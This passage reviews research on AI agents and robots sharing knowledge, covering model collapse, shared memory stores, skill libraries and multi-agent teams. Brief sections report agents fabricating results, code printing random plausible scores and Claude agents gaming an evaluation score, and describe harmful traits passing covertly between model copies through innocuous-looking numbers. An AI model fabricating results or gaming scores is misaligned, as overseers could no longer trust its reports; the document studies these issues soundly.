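The second task is weaker evidence for sharing than it looks in the table. A lone agent and ten agents that shared nothing each did about as well as the small-world network, and the pairs' lead over them was not statistically significant. The lone agent also had less experience to learn from than the ten together. The clearest result is therefore that too much sharing is harmful. Only the task with ten paths shows that the right amount of sharing beats none, and even there the lone agent did not get an equal budget.

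What the agents shared also mattered. When agents prioritised the experiences that seemed most instructive to them, performance fell in every group that shared, but prioritising did no harm to agents that kept their experiences to themselves. An agent may learn nothing from an experience that surprised another, so Nisioti and colleagues suggest that the receiver should reassess its importance.

### Groups of language models

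Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) later tried a similar game with language models in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*. They used Little Alchemy 2, which has 720 items and in which, for example, fire and water make steam. The only goal is to discover as many items as possible. Six copies of one model played at once, and each copy's prompt included its neighbours' recent attempts.

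Playing alone, the model did no better than an agent choosing combinations at random, and far worse than a program that picks items likely to lead to many others, a strategy that performs about as well as people do. In groups, it was slow to use what it saw, often making an item some time after a neighbour had.

Assuming the models copied their neighbours perfectly, groups did better than lone models, and pairs with visits did better than fully connected groups, which is the order Derex and Boyd found with people. The actual models copied imperfectly, and the order did not hold. Each model's ability to learn from others limited what the group could gain. Current models are much more capable than those of 2024, so this weakness may have shrunk.

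All these networks are limited because they set who talks to whom without regard to what anyone knows. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) replaced them with small programs that check each agent's knowledge before deciding what to send. A program might send a recipe only to agents that lack its ingredients, or report a failed combination to agents that could repeat it.

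Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote the programs. Over 200 rounds it revised the better ones or proposed different ones, and a simulation scored each by how many items ten agents together discovered in 150 steps. The agents were mostly simple simulated players modelled on human choices. Each could receive at most 20 messages per step, which ruled out flooding everyone with information.

Colas and colleagues ran the search five times. The best programs beat the best standard arrangement by 33% on average, and the top program beat it by 37%. The standard arrangements included no sharing, fixed pairs, pairs with visits and a random network. To find out why, they replayed each program's messages with the same senders, receivers and timing but with randomly chosen contents, and the advantage disappeared. The programs also worked with other kinds of agent, including language models, and in altered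 versions of the game.

Every arrangement in this test had ten agents with 150 steps each, so the comparison between them is fair. The test shows that better routing improves a group's results, but it doesn't show that the group beats one agent with 1,500 steps. The three studies come from overlapping teams, and Derex is a co-author of the latest, so an independent group has yet to confirm the pattern in a different kind of task.

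### When models learn from models

The shared information discussed so far has mostly been accurate, but it can get worse as agents pass it on. The GoalCycle3D agents, for example, which trained with nearly perfect experts, kept repeating a wrong route. Some copying errors are useful, and in the tournament they supplied new behaviour. But if each generation learns only from the last, losses of information build up.

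The best-known example in AI is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023 in *The Curse of Recursion*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Sampling is the basic reason that rare facts disappear when models learn from text written by other models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the model before it. Even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly, the fact has a 37% chance of being missing from the first set of 1,000. Once it is missing, no later model can learn it. After five generations, the chance that it has vanished is about 73%. Common facts survive, so the text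 becomes more typical with each generation. Real models also make mistakes, and later models learn those too.

This chain throws away the original text after one use, which developers have no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that quality did not collapse when each generation trained on the original data plus everything the models had written since. They also proved, for a simple kind of statistical model, that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting level if the data accumulates.

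Accumulation prevents collapse, but it doesn't produce improvement by itself because it adds no knowledge beyond the original data. It also increases the compute needed to train each generation. Groups of agents should keep the original measurements along with the summaries that agents write about them, so that later agents can check the summaries against the measurements.

Keeping the originals does not stop a model from passing on an unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers that did not mention animals. They then trained a second copy of the same model on the numbers. Before this training, the copy named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. Afterwards, it did so about 60% of the time.

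Harmful traits passed on in the same way. A model that had learned to give malicious answers wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model, trained on the remaining numbers, gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, while the original gave none. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Copies of one model can share what they learn most easily, but they are also the most exposed to this problem. Preventing it would require testing the model that wrote the messages as well as filtering them.

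## Language-model agents and robots that share what they learn

Language-model agents usually share knowledge through a common store, such as a folder of notes, a library of procedures or an archive of past experiments. An agent benefits from that knowledge only if it looks in the right part of the store.

Researchers can measure what a store adds by running the same agents with and without it. Some instead compare agents that have a store with a model given a plain prompt, and so count everything the agents would have worked out alone as a benefit of the store.

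### An archive of papers written by agents

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built AgentRxiv, a preprint server for AI agents that do research. Each "laboratory" is a team of language-model agents with roles such as PhD student and engineer. The agents read earlier work, plan an experiment, write and run the code, and upload a paper. Before each project, a laboratory reviews five agent-written papers from AgentRxiv and five papers from an ordinary preprint server.

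The task was to find better ways of prompting a small model, OpenAI's gpt-4o mini, to solve MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. With a plain prompt, the model solved 70.2%. Over the course of 40 papers, one laboratory raised the best score to 78.2%. The laboratory's best technique has the model reason through a problem in several ways and combines the answers, which takes more computation than a single answer.

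About four points of that eight-point gain came from the archive, and the rest came from trying many ideas. When Schmidgall and Moor cut off access to the agents' earlier papers, the best scores still reached 73.4% and 73.8%, but hardly improved after about ten papers. Three further runs with access averaged 77.4%. Scores with and without the archive are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many attempts on the same 500 problems.

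The archive in this experiment contained only the laboratory's own papers, so the laboratory can be seen either as a line of generations, each reading what the last one wrote, or as a single researcher who keeps a notebook. The experiment shows that a written record helps, but not that having several authors helps.

### Sharing between branches

*Group-Evolving Agents* studies sharing between agents that would otherwise develop separately. The agents rewrite the software around a language model, such as the tools it can use and the steps it follows, while the model's weights stay fixed. An archive keeps every working version. Each round *Group-Evolving Agents* goes through these steps:

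1. Give every agent in the archive a score, which is its success rate multiplied by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how far the set of tasks it solves differs from those of the four most similar agents.
2. Choose the two agents with the highest scores as parents.
3. Pool the changes that both parents have made to their own code, along with a failed task from each, the full log of the attempt and the test result.
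4. For each parent, have a reasoning model study the whole pool and suggest improvements.
5. Let each parent write a new version of itself, and add that version to the archive if it runs and can do basic coding.

An agent that solves 60% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.6 × √0.16 = 0.24. An agent that solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.5 × √0.36 = 0.30, so it ranks higher despite solving fewer tasks.

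The control is modelled on an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, and each of its agents learns only from its own history. Both methods produced the same number of agents, and each method cost about $13,000 on the first benchmark below.

| Benchmark | Initial agent | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
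| Polyglot (coding tasks in several languages) | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Both methods switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so the rise from 20% to 71% does not measure the effect of sharing. Because they switched at matching points, the upgrade alone doesn't explain the gaps of 14 and 20 points between them.

Those gaps are less certain than they look. The paper reports no repeat runs, and one lucky early change can affect everything that follows. The two SWE-bench scores also seem to come from different numbers of tasks. A score of 71.0% equals 355 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but no whole number out of 500 gives 56.7%. That score equals 34 out of 60.

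The agents' history gives better evidence that sharing helped. Of the nine changes to tools that mattered most, the best agent from the sharing method had eight and the best isolated agent had five. The isolated method also discovered the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent. In a separate test, the researchers put a bug into one agent's code. The agent repaired itself in 1.4 rounds on average when paired with a partner without the bug, and in five rounds on its own.

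Sharing took place between only two agents in each round, however, so the experiment says little about larger groups.

### The same experience, sooner

Sharing a memory can let agents learn in less time, though with the same total amount of practice. Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, tested this with ExpeL, an agent that records its successful attempts and draws general rules from them. Ten copies that answered 50 questions each and pooled their records and rules reached a success rate of 0.62. A single agent reached the same rate after answering 500 questions. Both figures are averages of eight repeats.

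The group therefore needed a tenth as many questions per agent but the same number in total, like the groups searching for a prize in a thousand boxes. Yamanaka and colleagues work for Kioxia, a memory-chip maker with an interest in agents storing more, but their result gives no sign that ten agents learn more than one agent with the same experience.

The pattern was similar in the parallel version of AgentRxiv, where three laboratories wrote 40 papers each and could read one another's work as soon as it appeared. Their best score was 79.8%, compared with 78.2% for the single laboratory, a difference of eight problems out of 500. The three laboratories averaged 78.7%. Together they wrote 120 papers for about $280, while the single laboratory wrote 40 for $92.

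The three laboratories working in parallel reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single laboratory took 23. If seven is the number per laboratory, the three had written about 21 papers in total, so sharing saved days but little work. Schmidgall and Moor also found that laboratories sometimes tested the same idea at the same time. They did not run a single laboratory for 120 papers, which would have been the equal-budget comparison.

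### Borrowed memories

If sharing mainly saves effort, it should help most when an agent can use lessons it didn't have to learn itself. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a store of lessons about problems that involve images, such as charts, documents and maps. Each lesson is a piece of advice, sometimes with the part of an image it refers to. One small model writes and revises the lessons, and another sorts them into a tree, merges similar ones and retrieves those that fit a new question.

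Zeng and colleagues tested two agent programs, OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek's harness, each with two language models. Each combination built a memory store from 1,000 practice questions, then attempted 4,538 other questions from 11 benchmarks once each. The store raised the average score by 1.7 to 4.9 points compared with having no memory.

That range measures the value of memory rather than sharing, because each system read lessons from its own practice. Zeng and colleagues also gave two of the systems the store that Codex had built with the Qwen model. The table shows average scores over the 11 benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

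| System | No memory | Its own store | Borrowed store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with the Gemma model | 44.0 | 48.2 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek's harness with the Qwen model | 50.4 | 53.4 | 54.6 |

An agent did about as well with a store of knowledge borrowed from another agent as with one it built itself, and borrowing let it skip 1,000 practice questions. This is good evidence that knowledge can pass between agents that use different models or different software.

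Zeng and colleagues then let a different agent program add lessons from another 1,000 questions to a store, and returned the store to its original owner. The owner's average rose by 2.1 points, and by 3.2 with the roles reversed. They did not test the owner after it had practised on the extra questions itself, so the gain may come from the extra lessons rather than the second contributor.

The quality of the contributor also seems to matter. Codex did better than DeepSeek's harness on a document-reading test, but its score fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after DeepSeek's harness added lessons to the store Codex used. After Codex added lessons to the store used by DeepSeek's harness, that harness's score rose from 52.3 to 65.9.

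*MemCollab* (2026) reports that giving an agent memories from an agent built on a different model can lower its performance, because the memories mix useful knowledge with the first model's habits. It has different models attempt the same task and compares their attempts, so that the shared memory keeps what is useful to both. Yudkowsky had made a stronger version of this objection to Hanson, predicting that AIs would form concepts that others could not use.

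*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes agents that work for different people and share experience. Sharing helped most when a user's own history contained nothing relevant, but a larger store of experience or more access to other people's preferences did not necessarily improve results. For example, agents can reuse the steps for changing a flight for any user, but not one traveller's preference for aisle seats. *MemCo* (2026) makes a similar point about agents in different environments, where the value of a shared experience depends on the receiving agent's situation.

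How well a store works also depends on what agents save in it. In another experiment, Yamanaka and colleagues had an agent answer questions about company rules with a limit of 100 document fetches. An agent that saved only the facts it needed for each question soon had to fetch the same documents again and reached the limit. One that saved whole documents kept answering for longer, but searching complete records takes more computation each time.

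### Skills and the need to check them

Some shared stores contain instructions instead of memories. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users whose agents drew on one library of skill files for six days. Each night, another agent studied the day's sessions and proposed changes to the skills. The system tested the old and new versions on relevant tasks and shared only the changes that performed better. Scores on four kinds of task rose by 6.3 to 11.8 points between the first and last days, while the language model stayed the same.

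These gains are hard to attribute to sharing because Ma and colleagues did not include a comparison group of users with separate libraries. Some of the improvement also appears to be chance. Scores rose from 24% to 32% on safety tasks and from 30.0% to 34.6% on search tasks, each after a night when the system only retested existing skills for those tasks, without adding or changing any.

The skills that helped were mostly basic procedures, such as checking that a file exists before reading it. In a small separate test, one round of changes raised the score for saving a report correctly from 28.3% to 100%, but the score on a task that involved working out deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Ma and colleagues conclude that shared skills help most when an agent lacks a procedure, and less when it has to reason carefully.

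A shared store can also spread mistakes. Schmidgall and Moor found that some of their agents invented results and that some of the code printed plausible scores generated at random. The researchers checked the code and output by hand before accepting a score. Anthropic runs teams of Claude Opus 4.6 agents that do alignment research and share findings through a forum and a store of code. Limiting how many solutions the agents could submit for scoring did not stop them from gaming the score. If such tricks reach the store, other agents can pick them up as easily as real discoveries.

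Coding agents can run tests to reject bad contributions, but many tasks have no such test. VentureBeat reports that the method in *Group-Evolving Agents* would need stronger filters for subjective tasks.

*Athanor* (2026) shows the benefit of a reliable check. Four agents worked on improving language models through further training. They could read one another's files, but for more than 15 hours none wrote notes for the others. Then one agent discovered that the models often got stuck repeating themselves, and found a change in training that cut these loops from 86 to 18 on a set of test answers. All four agents were using the change within six hours.

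The agents also exchanged checkpoints, or saved copies of a model's weights. Of the 32 checkpoints they evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents. A set of tests scored every checkpoint, so the agents could see which ones were worth training further. In this case, what the group learned went directly into the weights of an individual model, so it makes little sense to ask whether the group or the model improved.

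### Research teams with a common record

AI research is a natural use for shared stores because experiments take a lot of computing power and failed ones are worth remembering. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) gave nine agents a record of every experiment, a copy of the best model so far, a list of approaches that had failed and a forum. Three agents proposed experiments and six ran them. The agents criticised proposals on the forum before using computing power on them, and formed new teams when progress stopped.

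On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team ranked on average above 74.4% of human entries. Autoresearch, a single agent with the same language model and hardware for experiments, ranked above 66.1%. The difference was largest in drug discovery (64.5% against 46.2%). In a separate test on training a small language model, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65.

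This is a better result for groups than Yamanaka and colleagues' tie, because the team needed fewer experiments in total. A team that discusses its proposals may waste less computing power on poor ones. But only the experiment budget was equal, and nine agents probably used far more tokens than one. The team also differed from the single agent in its roles and discussions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared record.

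In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a longer, less organised run in which 13 agents worked on one problem for nearly 12 days without a planner or assigned tasks. They had to set the weights of a new language model without training it, using 141 existing models of different shapes. Each agent recorded its results, ideas and checks in an archive and linked them to the earlier work they built on. The archive also recommended experiments in neglected areas, to keep the agents from all following the current leader.

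The agents made 1,703 contributions and reduced the new model's error at predicting text from 3.39 to 1.90 bits per byte, 62% of the way to the level of an ordinary trained model of about the same size. The run shows that agents can build on one another's work for days without supervision. Measuring how much the archive contributed would also require a run without it.

Agents that share a record of finished work can still do the same thing at the same time. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents shared notes while rewriting a piece of software in assembly language. Within 13 minutes, two of them had separately built the same two features. In one case, neither agent had finished when the other started. In the other, one agent had announced its plan in a note, but the other would have had to reread that note to see it. The paper proposes an adviser that assigns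 the tasks, although Gao and Zhang had wanted to avoid a central planner.

### Ninety-six robots and one policy

The value of pooled experience is easier to see in robots, because each attempt takes real time. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots learned household and packing tasks with one shared policy. People first trained the policy with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised by themselves, while operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

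The system saves successful attempts in a shared store. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of data from shortly before the failure, finds the ten most similar moments in the store, and trains the policy on those more often. It then sends the updated policy to all the robots, so a robot that drops a charger can benefit from another robot's success in the same position.

The longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, takes two to three minutes. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that were not used in training.

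| Robots gathering experience | Success at packing |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

People controlling the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time. Training with four or eight robots made the policy worse, perhaps because there were too few successful attempts to learn from.

Each robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots gathered roughly 24 times as much experience as four. Training took seven to eight hours, and four robots would have needed about a week of continuous work to gather the same amount. The researchers did not test whether four robots would then have performed as well. They might not have, since robots of the same model differ slightly, and a policy trained on only a few may fit the peculiarities of those robots.

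How the policy used the shared experience also mattered. With 16 robots, it succeeded 86.7% of the time when its own failures determined what it practised, but only 64.2% when it practised all successful attempts equally. This 22.5-point difference is nearly twice the gain from expanding the fleet from 16 robots to 96. In Nisioti's game of combining elements, by contrast, agents did worse when they shared the experiences that had been most instructive to the sender.

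The fleet is strong evidence for pooling data but weaker evidence for social learning, because all the robots run versions of one policy and are usually counted as one learner. Their advantage comes from a program's ability to copy its weights to any number of machines, which Shah had used to argue that AI needs social learning less than people do.

### A shared store or a stronger model

Two of these papers report enough results to compare the gain from shared knowledge with the gain from changing the underlying model. Each figure in the table is an average over four benchmarks, which differ between the two papers. The EpiCon averages are calculated from its published scores.

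| Source | Weaker model alone | Weaker model with shared knowledge | Stronger model alone | Stronger model with shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and Moor | 64.5 (gpt-4o mini) | 68.3 | 76.6 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 78.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 36.2 (Qwen3.8-27B) | 46.9 | 48.0 (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 51.5 |

In Schmidgall and Moor's tests, the technique that their agents discovered raised gpt-4o mini's score by 3.8 points, while switching to Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it by 12.1, about three times as much. Their figures exclude reasoning models, which already do some of what the technique makes a model do.

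The gap is much smaller in the result from Zeng and colleagues, where the store added 10.7 points and the stronger model added 11.8. But these four benchmarks favour the store, which added only 4.9 points to the same system across all 11. More than half of the 10.7 points came from one test of mathematics with pictures, where the score rose from 20.4 to 45.2.

In both papers, the stronger model gained less from the shared knowledge than the weaker one did, 1.9 points versus 3.8 in one paper and 3.5 versus 10.7 in the other. That fits the idea that a strong model can work out for itself much of what a weaker one has to look up. The stronger model with the shared knowledge still scored highest in both papers. But a developer who cannot afford to train a better model can build a store of lessons from a thousand practice questions.

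## Whether the gains survive equal budgets and stronger models

Like shared knowledge, talking during a task may help stronger models less than weaker ones. If so, developers would have less reason to use a team as models improve. Tests that give a team and a single agent the same computing budget help separate the benefit of talking from the benefit of the team's extra computation.

### Four kinds of team

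Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran such a test on six sets of tasks with nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (This is not the team that studied conversations inside reasoning models.) Nearly every model attempted every set alone and in four kinds of team, which made 260 combinations:

- Independent: several agents work separately, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them.
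- Centralised: a lead agent hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with one another for several rounds and settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, who can also message one another.

Every design used the same tools and instructions and had a similar reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table gives a single agent's success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team. For example, a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +80.8%.

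| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
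| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change over all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but few individual results were close to it. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while others search company filings or assess operations, and a lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent had to do this work in sequence and covered less material.

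Crafting is a short sequence of steps. A lone agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for thinking. On average, a lone agent took 7.2 turns per task and a hybrid team took 44.3, so a budget of 4,800 tokens allows roughly 670 per turn for the lone agent and 110 for the hybrid team.

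The budgets were probably not quite equal. Kim and colleagues also report that lone agents succeeded about three to five times as often per token as the teams that communicated. Since the success rates were similar, the teams must have used more tokens, perhaps because the limit covered reasoning but not messages. If so, the teams had an advantage and still did no better on average.

### The 45% threshold

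Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results to predict when a team helps. In this model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × z

where z is how far the lone agent's success rate lies above average, in standard deviations. The benefit reaches zero at z = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which they translate into a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, they expect extra agents to cost more in coordination than they add. They call this capability saturation.

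On the two software benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether teams would help for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). The table also has exceptions. Lone agents succeeded at 62.9% of the office tasks, yet decentralised teams still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did much worse than lone agents, even though the lone agents were well below the threshold.

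The evidence for the 45% threshold is weaker than the evidence for the general pattern. The 0.040 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and if it were zero, the threshold would equal the average success rate of lone agents in the study. The threshold may therefore depend a good deal on which tasks Kim and colleagues chose.

They also repeated the analysis to account for the dependence between results from the same benchmark. The term that stayed significant links a lone agent's success rate to performance in general, so it mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The term that produces the threshold, −0.236, was not significant in this stricter analysis. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal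 principle.

Comparing models on the same task is a more direct test of whether better models need teams less. In one such comparison, teams of the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents, while decentralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. This fits with saturation, but the comparison covers only two models.

Teams that mixed strong and weak models under a lead agent scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. A strong model also helped more as a worker than as the leader, which supports the view that a group's performance depends on the ability of its members.

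### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. Lone agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams on 53.7%, and independent teams on 63.0%, which is only about 1.2 times the rate for lone agents.

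The independent teams did badly partly because their last step joined the answers together, mistakes included. A majority vote would have let the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones. In centralised teams, the leader could catch mistakes before combining the work. Agents in these teams left out an important earlier fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for agents working alone. Hybrid teams lost some of this benefit because they sent so many messages. Their agents misunderstood one another or clashed over who was doing what in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

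Once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measurements, the amplification figures did not significantly predict performance. How errors spread may therefore explain less of the difference between designs than the tokens and turns teams use to coordinate.

### When everyone starts with the same information

Even the agents in a well-organised team may have little to tell one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof that talk adds no information when all the agents start with the same information takes only a few steps. Let Y be the correct answer and X everything that all the agents receive, such as the question and any documents. Their messages depend only on X and on random choices made while writing, which have nothing to do with Y. Processing information can rearrange it or lose some of it, but cannot add to it, a result known as the data processing inequality. So

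I(Y; messages | X) = 0

which means that someone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from the messages. If five detectives have read the same case file, the minutes of their meeting cannot contain a clue that is not in the file.

The proof describes an ideal reader who notices everything in X, which real models don't do. It also excludes outside feedback, such as the results of running code or searching the web, which can give the agents information that X did not contain.

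Communication can be essential when agents hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose three agents each see one fair coin flip and must work out whether the number of heads is odd. Even two of the results give no information about the answer, so the agents have to combine all three.

Tran and Kiela apply the data processing inequality to summaries. If one agent reads everything and passes a summary to a second, the second cannot have more information about the answer than the first. The first agent could write the same summary and answer from it, so its best possible accuracy is at least as high as the second's. The argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything it has read, however long the text.

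The test with equal thinking tokens covered three model families and five team designs, including debate and role specialisation. The lone agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except 100 thinking tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. Lone agents averaged 29.0% at that budget and debates 37.0%, while at 500 tokens the averages were 39.0% and 38.0%.

These results are closer to a tie than a win for lone agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 96 comparisons from the study and found that the teams were only 0.7 points behind on average and were ahead in 32. However, the lone agents reached about the same accuracy with fewer thinking tokens.

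### Debates against votes

A team's lead over a single answer can disappear when the team is compared with a majority vote, as one case in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit shows. The case covers 14 combinations of model and benchmark from research by Choi, Zhu and Li. A single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, and a debate between five agents reached 71.5%. But a majority vote on the answers the agents wrote before debating was correct 74.7% of the time, so the debate used extra tokens and scored about three points lower.

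The same pattern appears across the nine studies in the audit.

| Teams compared with | Comparisons | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from one model | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several answers from one model, usually with a vote | 360 | −5.1 points |
| One agent or vote with a matched budget | 114 | −1.2 points |
| The last two rows combined | 474 | −4.2 points |

The average team already did worse than a single answer, and it fell further behind when the comparison became harder. Teams did worse on average in all eight studies that used repeated answers or matched budgets. The ninth study, which used roughly comparable computation but didn't match it question by question, favoured teams by 2.0 points.

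The loss is small where the budget was matched. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the nine studies in the audit rather than sampling them at random, and six of them were sceptical examinations of teams. We therefore can't use the averages to estimate how often teams help in general.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion weights. Five copies that debated hard multiple-choice questions for three rounds were right 56.7% of the time and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers was right 58.1% of the time and used 13,982 tokens per question. The difference in accuracy was within the margin of error, but the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that did not talk.

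### How talk can mislead

Discussion can correct a wrong agent, but it can also persuade a right one to change its mind. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into a formula. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, then

change in accuracy = a(1 − p) − bp

Interaction leaves average accuracy unchanged when p = a / (a + b), where p is the share of agents that start out right, a is the rate at which wrong agents are corrected, and b is the rate at which right agents are misled. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%.

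If advice from other agents corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, agents that start at 60% accuracy gain 12 points (0.3 × 0.4) and lose 6 (0.1 × 0.6), a net gain of 6. Agents that start at 90% gain only 3 points, because few of their answers are wrong, and lose 9, because most are right. Their accuracy falls by 6 points even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as a right one.

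| Rounds of talk | Start at 60% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 69.6% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 78.2% |

Both groups drift towards 75%, which is one reason capable agents might gain less from talking. But that threshold rises to 94% if a better model is misled at a rate of only 0.02, and a reliable test that rejects bad changes would push it close to 100%. So whether talk stops helping as models improve depends partly on whether they also become harder to mislead.

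In practice, an agent's chance of changing its answer depends on how many others agree, but the formula assumes it doesn't. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, agents abandoned a wrong answer 4.4% of the time when all four peers shared it, and 63% of the time when the peers' messages came from unrelated questions.

### Long tasks and parallel tasks

The arguments for a lone agent depend on it being able to use everything it has read. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, examine what happens if it becomes less reliable as its context grows. They compare the extra chance of a mistake when an agent works with a long history (the attention tax) with what a new agent loses by starting from a summary of that history (the handoff tax).

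Their example is an agent that checks a list of financial transactions, one per step. Each transaction adds k = 400 tokens to the context, and a summary contains s = 300. They assume that the chance of a mistake rises by about λ = 0.000005 for each token in the context, and that a handoff costs about h = 0.02, or two percentage points. Handing over to a new agent after every transaction becomes better when the list is longer than

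2(h + λs) / (λk) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5

One agent should therefore check lists of up to 21 transactions by itself. From about the twelfth transaction, continuing alone adds more risk than a handoff would, but the team needs ten more transactions to make up for the risk its earlier handoffs added. On a long list, the best arrangement gives each agent √(2h / λk), or four to five transactions, which limits the number of handoffs.

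If reliability does not fall as the context grows, λ is zero and every handoff is a loss. Tran and Kiela describe this case, so the two papers agree once the assumption is clear. According to Anchan and Sen, the ordering in Tran and Kiela's own experiments reversed when they heavily corrupted the text the agents read.

Anchan and Sen also tested their theory on a real model. They measured how much accuracy it lost as its context grew and at a handoff, then predicted that a team of agents doing five steps each would beat one agent on lists longer than about ten steps. The team won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine points of the predictions. Anchan and Sen didn't test lists shorter than 20 steps, so they didn't confirm where the advantage begins. The test used only one model and one task.

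Other researchers have had more dramatic results on long tasks. Anchan and Sen cite Meyerson and colleagues, who solved a million-step puzzle without an error by giving each step to a fresh agent and having several agents vote on it. In another study, a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task that required a lot of reading. But in that study, a vote among repeated answers beat six automatic methods for designing teams in almost every comparison.

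The theory also predicts a benefit from splitting a task into parallel branches. If one agent works through every branch in a single context, its history keeps growing, and its extra risk grows with the square of the total work. With a fresh context for each branch, the extra risk grows only in proportion to the number of branches. But a single agent could also clear its context between branches and keep a short summary, in which case the benefit comes from managing the context, and a second agent mainly saves time.

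The time a team saves depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, report that team gains follow the laws that govern groups of computers, and so depend on the structure of the task. Under Amdahl's law, the best known of these, if a fifth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than five times as fast.

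### When agents hold different information

Teams should have an advantage when different agents know different things, but they often fail to use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 the same four facts, which favoured a wrong answer. Six other facts pointed to the right answer, but each agent saw only two of them.

The debating teams were right 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a vote among five agents that did not talk. Both did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. A single agent that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. All the agents mentioned their private facts in only 6% of cases, so the teams did badly mainly because the agents didn't share what the others needed to know, not because talking couldn't help.

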